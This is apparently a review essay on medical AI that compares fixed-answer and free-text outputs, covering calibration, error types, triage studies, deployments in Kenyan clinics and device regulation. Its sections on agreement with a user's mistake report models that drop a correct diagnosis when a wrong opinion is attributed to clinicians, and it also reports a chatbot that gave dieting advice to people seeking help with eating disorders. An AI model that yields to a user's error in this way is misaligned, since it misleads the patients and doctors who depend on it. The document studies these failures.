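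Conformal methods can also work on free text. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split a reply into claims, score each one and remove those below a cut-off. They use labelled examples to choose a cut-off so that a reference source supports every remaining claim in a chosen share of replies, such as 90%. The guarantee holds only if the questions are exchangeable and the examples are labelled correctly. The replies may still not be useful, because a system could meet the guarantee by deleting almost everything, including a true warning that the patient needed.

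Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) tested an extension of conformal prediction on medical questions in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. The extension adapts the guarantee to different kinds of question, so good results on easy questions are less likely to hide poor results on hard ones.

Exchangeability is hard to satisfy in medicine. Moving from exam questions to real hospital cases would break it, and a new model version could too. The cut-offs that You and colleagues tuned on CARE-Bench had no conformal guarantee, and they raised more false alarms than intended on the test cases. Chance may explain some of the difference, but developers should expect some drift even between similar groups of patients.

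### How the two formats compare

A model's confidence is much easier to obtain when the answers come from a fixed list. A decision model returns a probability for every answer in one pass, while computing semantic entropy requires generating several replies and comparing their meanings. But these probabilities are not necessarily more useful than semantic entropy for deciding which answers to withhold.

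*Jev in Medicine* compares Jev with GPT-6 Sol, which chose from the same options but wrote its probabilities as text. On MetaMedQA, Jev had a lower calibration error than GPT-6 Sol with medium reasoning (0.063 against 0.146) and a higher AUROC (0.845 against 0.801). GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of at least 0.90 to 180 of its 237 wrong answers, while Jev did so for 48 of its 346.

Even so, Jev was no better when both models retained about half their answers. Jev retained 49.7% and got 93.9% of those right, while GPT-6 Sol retained 52.8% and got 94.2% right. GPT-6 Sol made fewer errors to begin with, which made up for its confidence being a poorer guide to which answers were wrong. The cut-off for GPT-6 Sol had to be much higher than 0.90, because it gave 93% of its answers at least that probability.

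Smaller generative models did much worse in the rheumatology study, where the probabilities that Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B wrote separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. A hospital that can only run a small model on its own computers might therefore benefit more from a decision model, provided it tests that model on its own task. Reading probabilities directly from a general model does not reliably solve this problem. Gemma4-31B, which had good accuracy in the tests by Du and colleagues, gave 96.9% of its answers a probability of at least 0.90, but only 66.5% of those answers were right.

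These comparisons all used lists, so they do not show how well withholding works when a model writes a full reply. A reply can contain several claims, and one confidence value for the whole text does not show which claim is doubtful. If a chatbot withholds its reply to the patient with abdominal symptoms because a painkiller dose looks uncertain, the patient also loses the correct advice to go to hospital. A triage tool can also delay care if its confidence in "urgent care" falls just below the cut-off and the label is held for review. In both formats, developers need to decide what the patient sees while an answer is withheld.

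## Which errors each format makes and how they harm patients

Any confidence cut-off lets some wrong answers through. The harm they do depends on the type of error, who could notice it and what that person does next. The table shows what each type of error could look like in the abdominal case.

| Format | Error | Example | Who could notice | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Wrong label: another listed answer was right | "Nonurgent appointment" for appendicitis | A nurse who reviews the case | The appendix bursts before the appointment |
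| Fixed list | Forced label: no listed answer is right | "Kidney stone", from a list without appendicitis | A doctor who considers diseases outside the list | Tests and treatment for the wrong disease |
| Fixed list | Lost nuance: the label is right but too simple | "Urgent care", with no advice about eating | A nurse who speaks to the patient | The patient eats, which can delay surgery |
| Free text | Hallucination: false or unsupported content | A visit summary that mentions an earlier appendix removal | The patient, or a doctor who checks the record | The next doctor rules out appendicitis |
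| Free text | Omission | No mention of pregnancy | Someone who knows what the reply should cover | A missed ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal |
| Free text | Wrong detail inside a right answer | Correct advice to go to hospital, with ten times the normal painkiller dose | A pharmacist or doctor | An overdose |
| Free text | Contradiction | "Go to hospital now", then "see how you feel on Monday" | Any careful reader | The patient follows the less urgent advice |
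| Free text | Agreement with a user's mistake | The patient blames last night's dinner, and the reply agrees | Someone who doubts the patient's explanation | The patient stays at home |

When a model summarizes a medical record, researchers can define some of these errors by comparing the summary with the record. *Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation*, which covers newborns in intensive care, defines an omission as information in the record that the summary leaves out, an unsupported assertion as a claim absent from the record, and a contradiction as a claim that conflicts with it. A patient's question to a chatbot usually comes without a record, so someone with medical knowledge has to judge the reply.

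Some errors occur in both formats. A model that chooses from a list can also be swayed by a user's mistaken belief.

### One under-triage error in each format

Suppose the patient in the abdominal case has appendicitis and both systems under-triage, meaning they advise less urgent care than the patient needs. The triage tool returns "nonurgent appointment". The chatbot writes that a stomach infection is the most likely cause, recommends rest and fluids, and suggests seeing a doctor if the pain lasts more than a few days. Either way, the patient stays home with untreated appendicitis.

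The triage tool's four labels allow only twelve kinds of error, so a developer can count how often this one occurs. In the CARE-Bench test by You and colleagues, Jev under-triaged 4 of the 26 stages that called for urgent care, choosing self-care for two and a nonurgent appointment for the other two. That is 15%, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 4% to 35%. After release, a hospital could keep counting by looking up which patients received a less urgent label and later needed surgery.

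Someone first has to decide whether the chatbot's advice to wait "a few days" counts as under-triage. The reply could also contain an error nobody thought to look for, such as a suggestion to take a laxative for the cramps. If that suggestion appears in one reply in 10,000, the chance that it never appears in a test of 5,000 conversations is $0.9999^{5000} \approx 61\%$. Among a million real replies, it would appear about 100 times.

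A chatbot could have many rare errors of this kind. If it had 200, each as rare as the laxative sentence, about 2% of its replies would contain one, but around 120 of the errors would never appear in the test.

A rare label error may also not appear in a test. But if a tool makes no such error in 5,000 urgent cases, its developer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.06%. A chatbot's developer can calculate the same kind of limit for harmful replies in general, but that limit holds only if the graders recognize every harmful sentence.

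### Tessa

The chatbot Tessa originally used prewritten replies to deliver a programme to prevent eating disorders. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health* reports that the programme reduced concerns about weight and body shape among at-risk American women. In 2023, after the company that ran Tessa added generative features, the chatbot gave dieting advice to people who had come for help with eating disorders, and its operators took it offline.

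*All in the Name of Artificial Intelligence* mentions that an eating-disorder chatbot, presumably Tessa, was suspended that year, and notes that randomized trials had not prevented its harmful advice. Trials of prewritten replies could not have prevented it, because the new sentences did not exist yet.

Tessa had given poor replies before. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* describes a user who wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognising your great qualities!" A rule-based chatbot can make this mistake by sending a prewritten message at the wrong moment, although the article cites such replies as evidence that Tessa was never purely rule-based.

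### What models leave out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured the potential harm of free-text advice in 100 cases based on written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. The team wrote a rubric for each case, listing actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a test or stopping a drug. Three physicians rated each of the 4,249 actions for its benefits and harms. The team then tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools that search medical sources before answering.

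Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest rates. A hypothetical doctor who did nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so the worst system reduced that risk by only about a third and the best by about 92%.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. These are especially hard for a doctor to notice because an incomplete answer can look complete. But the true share of harmful omissions may be lower. The grading program often counted an action as missing when the reply implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The harm rates also assume that the doctor treats the reply as a complete plan. They measure potential harm, since no patient received this advice.

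Models make a different mix of errors when they are shown the possible answers. In *Error Direction of Large Language Models on Medical Multiple-Response Questions*, Ran, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave five models 300 Chinese medical entrance exam questions that required them to select every correct option. The models answered in Chinese and English and got 84.23% completely right, compared with 96.75% of questions with a single answer.

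At first, omissions seemed more common than wrong selections, at 8.17% against 6.70%. But each question had an average of 2.79 correct options and only 1.21 incorrect ones, so models had more than twice as many chances to leave something out. Ran and colleagues therefore divided each type of error by the number of chances to make it:

$$\text{omissions: } \frac{299}{8{,}380} = 3.57\%, \qquad \text{wrong selections: } \frac{242}{3{,}620} = 6.69\%.$$

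By this measure, models were nearly twice as likely to select a wrong option as to miss a correct one.

One likely reason for the contrast with NOHARM is that a list shows the model every correct action, while a free-text answer requires it to generate each one. But the two results are not directly comparable. NOHARM's 80% is a share of severe errors and does not account for how many chances there were to make each type of error. The exam study counted all errors equally, whether or not they would harm a patient.

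### Invented and altered details

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. Some of this spread could come from differences in what researchers count, such as sentences with errors or summaries with errors. If 1.5% of sentences contain a hallucination and the errors are independent, about 26% of 20-sentence summaries would contain at least one ($1 - 0.985^{20} \approx 0.26$).

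Researchers also differ in how strictly they define a hallucination. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* examines 31 summaries of calls about people with heart attacks. The reviewers counted even reasonable inferences as hallucinations if nobody had stated them on the call, such as that a patient with normal vital signs was stable. More worryingly, the model sometimes recorded a drug as given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready. The receiving hospital might then skip a dose that the patient needed.

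Many hallucinations are wrong details in otherwise accurate text. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* reports hallucination rates of 23% to 25% for four models that summarized reports on removing blood clots from stroke patients. About 45% of the hallucinations put the blood vessel on the wrong side, and 31% misidentified the vessel that doctors had reopened. A summary that says "left" instead of "right" reads just as smoothly, and a busy doctor may be using it to avoid reading the full report.

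Psychiatric notes leave more room for unsupported interpretation. *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* found 134 errors in 20 notes that a language model had rewritten. Speculation was the most common type, with 55 instances across 19 of the notes.

Most of these errors may do little harm. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* covers summaries that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old models, wrote for 100 visits. The summaries contained hallucinations and omissions, but the average error had a low potential for harm. Even with a low average, a few errors could be dangerous, such as a missing allergy.

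Errors matter more in treatment advice. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that, for strokes, language models working alone had an average hallucination rate of 33.6% and an omission rate of 38.5%. A system of several cooperating models lowered these to 20.6% and 24.5%. Omissions were more common than hallucinations in both setups, as they were among the severe errors in NOHARM.

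### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient mentioned a misleading opinion about the symptoms, such as a friend's reassurance. Every reply had to include an explanation and one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to an emergency department now.

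ChatGPT Health chose C in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, an under-triage rate of 51.6%. It also recommended more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses to nonurgent cases (64.8%).

The 51.6% comes from 64 responses to only four written cases about two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), so it does not mean that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, ChatGPT Health never under-triaged.

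The explanations helped the researchers see what had gone wrong. One asthma reply from ChatGPT Health identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor ventilation, but then gave reasons for thinking the danger was not immediate, including that the patient could still speak in full sentences. A doctor could catch the error by reading this explanation, but not from the letter C alone.

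ChatGPT Health also failed to reliably show a prewritten safety message, a banner with a link to a suicide crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained no test results, but in none of the 16 when it included normal results. Only four of the 14 versions of seven such cases ever triggered it. This is a labelling error because the system failed to recognize when to show the banner, whose wording was not at fault.

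Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six other models on the basic versions of the same 60 cases. They varied how the case was written and how the model had to answer:

| How the case was written | How the model answered | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
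| Original | Letter with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| In a patient's style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| In a patient's style | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

On the original wording, free text made little difference to overall accuracy but doubled under-triage of the emergencies. In every free-text error on patient-style emergencies, the judge models scored the advice as C. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to an emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check them. When the models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

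Whether the conditional advice is an error depends on what the patient does with it. A patient with a meter might check and leave for hospital within minutes, but one who delays the check could become dangerously ill. A physician who reviewed two of these replies considered them safe.

Requiring a model to choose a letter can also cause errors. In a separate experiment with a different asthma case, when the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. All three recommended it in every free-text run. Neither experiment can fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring, because the models wrote new replies for each format.

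Small comparisons of real products do not clearly favour either format. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the British health service's online symptom checker missed one of five emergencies, recommending a call with a nurse for a case of acute glaucoma. ChatGPT and Gemini recognized all five, but both recommended overly urgent care for a kidney infection. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy of Ada Health and WebMD*, an older study of 37 emergency department patients, found that the symptom checker Ada gave unsafe triage advice for five patients, WebMD's symptom checker for seven, ChatGPT 4.0 for eight and ChatGPT 3.5 for 15.

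Newer chatbots still under-triage, some more often than others. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports under-triage rates of 4.7% for ChatGPT-5.5, 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% for Grok 4.1 on questions about breathing problems. Among the 50 high-risk questions, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.

### Agreement with a user's mistake

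A language model asked for a second opinion may adopt the first one even when it is wrong, which is when a second opinion is most useful. In ROUNDS, Fang and colleagues had a model give its own free-text diagnosis, then presented a wrong diagnosis and asked it to reconsider. They attributed the wrong diagnosis either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours with no medical training, and added no new facts about the patient.

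On MedQA cases, the seven models averaged 51.5% final accuracy after the neighbours' suggestion and 29.8% after the clinicians'. Med42-8B, a medically trained model, fell to 7.7% after the clinicians' suggestion. Some of the gap could come from other differences in wording, so the team repeated the test on GPT-5-mini and changed only the description of the source. Its accuracy was still lower with clinicians (64.9%) than with neighbours (71.8%).

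Giving weight to a doctor's opinion is often sensible, and the models became more accurate when more members of an imaginary panel supported the right diagnosis. But a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a mistaken diagnosis could come away more confident in it, and neither would then be likely to catch the error.

A fixed list of answers does not stop a misleading opinion from changing a model's choice. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that, in cases where two levels of urgency were acceptable, ChatGPT Health's choice of letter shifted in 32 of 240 responses when the case included a misleading opinion, such as a friend's reassurance, and in 8 of 240 when it did not. The harm was probably limited, since 30 of the 32 stayed within the acceptable range.

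### The model's error and the user's misreading

A patient can also be harmed when the model has the right knowledge but the conversation goes wrong. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to read scenarios describing an illness, name relevant conditions and choose among five actions, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or any other source they would normally use at home. Those without an assigned model mostly used web searches and trusted health websites.

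The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and later examined what the models had told the participants. This makes it possible to see where the right answer was lost:

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned by the model in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
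| Named in the participant's final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, 29 percentage points were lost before the model had given the participant a relevant condition. Some participants gave too little information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never mentioned further symptoms. The models also misread messages and gave inconsistent advice. When two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

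At least another 31 points were lost between GPT-4o's replies and the participants' final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants named in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants chose only slightly better than at random.

The errors about what to do came more from the models themselves. When given the full scenario directly, without a participant, the models chose the right action 56.3% of the time on average. Participants who used the models chose correctly less than 44.2% of the time, at least 12 points lower. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group did better at naming conditions.

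These results come from 2024 models and from people who were not ill. Patients in pain might describe their symptoms in more detail, or might be too distressed to read a long reply. Using simulated patients in place of the participants gave misleadingly good results, with 60.7% naming a relevant condition, so tests that rely on them may miss much of this problem.

A triage label might reduce the second loss, because the patient would receive one action instead of several possible diagnoses to choose from. It would not help with missing information, and the patient could still ignore it. Bean and colleagues did not test such a tool.

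Physicians also leave out useful advice from AI. In a randomized study within NOHARM, 101 US physicians wrote treatment plans with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 improved their plans, but they often omitted appropriate actions it suggested, and their plans still scored lower than those of leading models alone. If the physicians had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's advice alone, so they must have contributed useful actions that the model missed.

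### Benefits in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence on real patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship. A tool called AI Consult uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes during each visit. It returns a green, yellow or red rating with a written reason and a suggested action, and the officer has to view a red alert before continuing.

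The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. That is about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. But several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda, and the reviewers saw only the notes, so better record-keeping could have made the care look better than it was. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

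In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed their patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

The raw rate of treatment failure was slightly higher with AI, but after adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower. The groups were unevenly spread across the clinics, and one clinic had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted result runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial does not show that the tool prevented treatment failures. The tool did improve the officers' notes, including the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans.

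Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. In 71.6% of cases, the experts judged that the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified. As in the British study, much of the potential benefit was lost after the model gave its advice.

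Individual patients can still benefit. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, heard an abnormal sound in a baby's heart and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri believes that without AI Consult the baby would have gone home undiagnosed.

Neither such a case nor a rare death caused by bad advice would change the average much in a trial of this size. There were six deaths and 27 hospital admissions during the trial, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in events this rare.

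## What medical device rules ask of each format

Regulators rarely require a trial as large as Penda's before a medical AI product goes on sale. In the United States, most AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is much like one already on sale, and does not have to show that patients benefit, according to the medical reference company epocrates. This route suits a product with a fixed set of results but fits free text badly. In September 2026, a government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI.

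### Why a fixed output is easier to approve

In September 2026, the FDA cleared Chest XRay, software from DeepHealth that marks suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that DeepHealth built it on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The findings it marks include lung nodules and pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung), according to Hall's *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (2026). The product marks only the kinds of finding that its developers defined in advance, although some foundation models can write whole reports.

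Testers can therefore calculate two rates for each finding. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of patients with the condition that the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition that the software does not flag. Suppose a product has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90% for pneumothorax, and 1% of a hospital's patients have one. In 10,000 X-rays, it would find 95 of the 100 cases and raise 990 false alarms, so only about 9% of its flags would be right. A reviewer can judge whether radiologists could work with that many alarms, and can run an older product on the same images to compare them.

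A fixed output also makes updates easier to control. The FDA cleared UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, in December 2025. A doctor sets the starting dose of insulin, the maximum dose and the rule for adjusting it. The patient reports blood sugar readings by voice or text, and the software computes the instructions. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a plan that lets the company make six categories of change, such as adding a language or a newly approved insulin. After each change, the software must pass every automated test, and the dosing logic must stay deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same dose.

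None of this shows that patients do better. The "clinical studies" entry in the FDA's summary for UpDoc is only "not applicable". Epocrates notes that developers have validated almost all authorized AI devices solely on accuracy or other indirect measures.

### What free text lacks

The same review would be hard to carry out on a chatbot that answers the patient with abdominal pain. Testers could not work out which patients and questions to include from a purpose as broad as "answers health questions". They calculate sensitivity and specificity by counting definite results, but a single reply can contain a correct diagnosis, a needless warning and a wrong dose. They can score such a reply with a rubric, though physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion. There is also no authorized free-text product to compare the chatbot with. After an update, testers cannot require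 the same output as before, because two differently worded replies may be equally good.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper describing a possible alternative, a "competency-based assessment" modelled on how doctors qualify and practise. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA thinks there are too many possible inputs and outputs to test, and that it is considering benchmarks before approval, inspired by the exams, supervision and public reporting that doctors face.

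The comparison with doctors is weakest on exams, since multiple-choice scores poorly predict how often a model answers a typed question correctly. It is stronger on supervision. The FDA asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for close monitoring afterwards, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Monitoring could catch rare errors that pre-release tests miss, but someone would have to recognize and report them, and the first patients to receive the bad advice would bear the risk.

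The paper also proposes judging risk by how far the software goes beyond giving information towards acting by itself, and by how much harm a wrong output could do. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that products for patients may need stronger controls, because patients are less able to recognize errors. Covington points out that the paper does not explain how much evidence each level of risk would require.

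These are only ideas so far. The FDA states on the page for its paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, that the paper is not draft guidance and does not address whether the approaches would need new legal powers. The paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Covington notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and the main guidance followed years later.

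The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee had already held two meetings on generative devices. Craven (2024) reports in *Generative AI* that participants at the first, in November 2024, discussed how to evaluate these devices and at times disagreed about the FDA's role. The second, in November 2025, was about devices for mental health. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the chair, Ami Bhatt, explained at the start that the meeting would not focus on broadly available generative tools, the ones most people use.

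### Products on the US market and in review

| Product | What the user gets | US status |
|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth Chest XRay | Marks on an X-ray for defined findings | Cleared September 2026 |
| UpDoc | Insulin instructions within a doctor's settings | Cleared December 2025 |
| Aidoc First Read | Draft text for a chest X-ray report | Breakthrough designation only |
| Harrison.ai's reporting software | Draft text for a radiology report | Breakthrough designation only |
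| Limbic | Therapy by phone with an AI voice agent | In an FDA pilot, exempt from premarket authorization |
| Dexcom's generative feature | Wellness recommendations based on glucose data | No premarket submission required, according to Dexcom |

Breakthrough designation gives a company priority in review and closer contact with the FDA during development, but does not allow it to sell the product. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that Aidoc received the designation in June 2026, and Harrison.ai announced its own in late November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). In chest radiology, the FDA has cleared software that marks findings but not yet software that writes the report.

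In June 2026, the maker of UpDoc announced an FDA-cleared platform that uses language models to talk to patients, which seems to contradict the spokesperson's statement that the FDA had authorized no generative device. In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics could not tell whether the announcement referred to the product cleared in December or a newer one. The FDA's summary of the December clearance mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. Innolitics thinks a language model probably collects the patient's readings and passes them to fixed dosing software. If so, UpDoc is an authorized product that contains a language model, but the clearance covers a dose calculator and not open medical advice.

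### When software counts as a device

Software needs FDA authorization only if it is a medical device, and that depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must meet all four of these conditions, which the law firms Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) discuss:

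- It does not process or analyze medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors.
- It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, on prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

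Radiology software fails the exemption's condition on images whether it marks a finding or writes a paragraph. A triage tool that tells patients "urgent care" cannot use the exemption either, because its users are not health care professionals. In its January 2026 guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, FDA confirms that its device policies still apply to patient-facing software that meets the definition of a device.

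For a doctor's tool, the answer format can determine whether the exemption from device rules applies. "Appendicitis, 0.64" gives the doctor no reasons to review, so a decision model would need to add something, such as the findings behind the answer. An assistant that lists several possible causes and quotes a guideline for each has a stronger case for exemption, although a cited source may not support the text. The FDA's 2022 guidance also counted software as a device if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment instead of a list of options. Under the 2026 version, the agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

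The FDA issued the revision without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

UpDoc and ChatGPT Health can both discuss blood sugar with someone who has diabetes, but their makers state different purposes, which affects whether device rules apply. UpDoc's maker states that the app manages medication, so it is a device. OpenAI says it does not intend ChatGPT Health for diagnosis or treatment, and MedTech Dive reports that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview. ChatGPT Health can still tell a patient with dangerously high blood sugar how soon to see a doctor, and in tests it sometimes advised waiting when the patient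 needed emergency care.

A company that put a general decision model such as Jev into a triage tool for patients would become the manufacturer of a device, but the model is not a device merely because someone could use it for triage. The FDA takes the same view of generative products, and the device maker has to evaluate the finished product even if another company supplies the model.

### The EU and the UK

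EU law also starts from the maker's stated purpose. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. An independent organization called a notified body must assess it before it is sold. A tool that suggests a diagnosis such as appendicitis or assigns an urgency level would normally need this assessment, while a general chatbot with no medical claims would not. Free-text tools can be certified. Prof. Valmed, an assistant that uses a language model to answer health professionals' questions, received class IIb certification in 2025.

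The EU's AI Act adds a second set of rules. AI devices that a notified body must assess count as high-risk, and their makers will have to state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. That is straightforward for a product that assigns one of four urgency levels, but the maker of a free-text product would first have to decide what counts as an accurate reply.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, extended the compliance deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028, partly because technical standards were lacking. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

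Device makers had hoped for more than a delay, and the industry association MedTech Europe objects that they will face parallel requirements under the AI Act and device law. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, partly answers this objection in *Artificial intelligence*, which says that a single integrated assessment will cover both. A European Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026) by the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the EU (2026).

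The EU's AI Act has applied to the general-purpose models behind general chatbots since August 2025. Its obligations for these models concern matters such as documentation and copyright, and do not require anyone to test the chatbots' medical advice.

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) made a similar distinction in a 2023 blog post. It said a general language model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims, but probably is one if a developer adapts it for a medical purpose. Under NHS England guidance from 2025, software that listens to a consultation and writes a summary needs at least class I status, the lowest class. Manufacturers can declare most class I products compliant themselves, so some free-text devices can reach British clinics without an outside review of what they write.

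### Whether the line is in the right place

Critics object that these rules put the heaviest burden on narrow tools, while the public uses general ones that no regulator has reviewed. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that commercial chatbots are among the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of the patient group Generation Patient wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. The rules also give companies a reason to avoid clear medical claims. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, said that many companies are sticking to administrative tools until the FDA explains what it will require, because none really wants to be the test case.

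The US Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device manufacturers and AI developers, defends the current definition of "device". In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it argues that the term should not include tools outside the statutory definition, and warns that badly designed rules could delay patients' access to useful products. A broader definition could also be hard to limit, because people look up symptoms in search engines and books too.

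The legal argument is strong because the FDA cannot rewrite the statute. The argument about access needs better evidence. Chatbots did not help people choose the right action in the British experiment, though newer models may do better.

The case for an exemption is also weaker for a dedicated health service than for a general chatbot. ChatGPT Health invites people to connect their medical records and ask about their own results, so it is hard to compare with a reference book. Regulators could require such a service to report serious errors and publish its under-triage rate without approving every answer in advance. According to Covington, the FDA acknowledges in its discussion paper that some or all of the generative tools now used in health care may not be devices, but does not explain which ones are.

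## Systems that combine the two formats

The insulin app UpDoc may already combine the two formats, if a language model talks to the patient and fixed software calculates the dose. Supporters of such designs think developers should choose a format for each step of a system, not for the whole product. Q2ATransformer builds a compromise between the formats into a single network, while such designs keep separate parts that people can test and replace one at a time.

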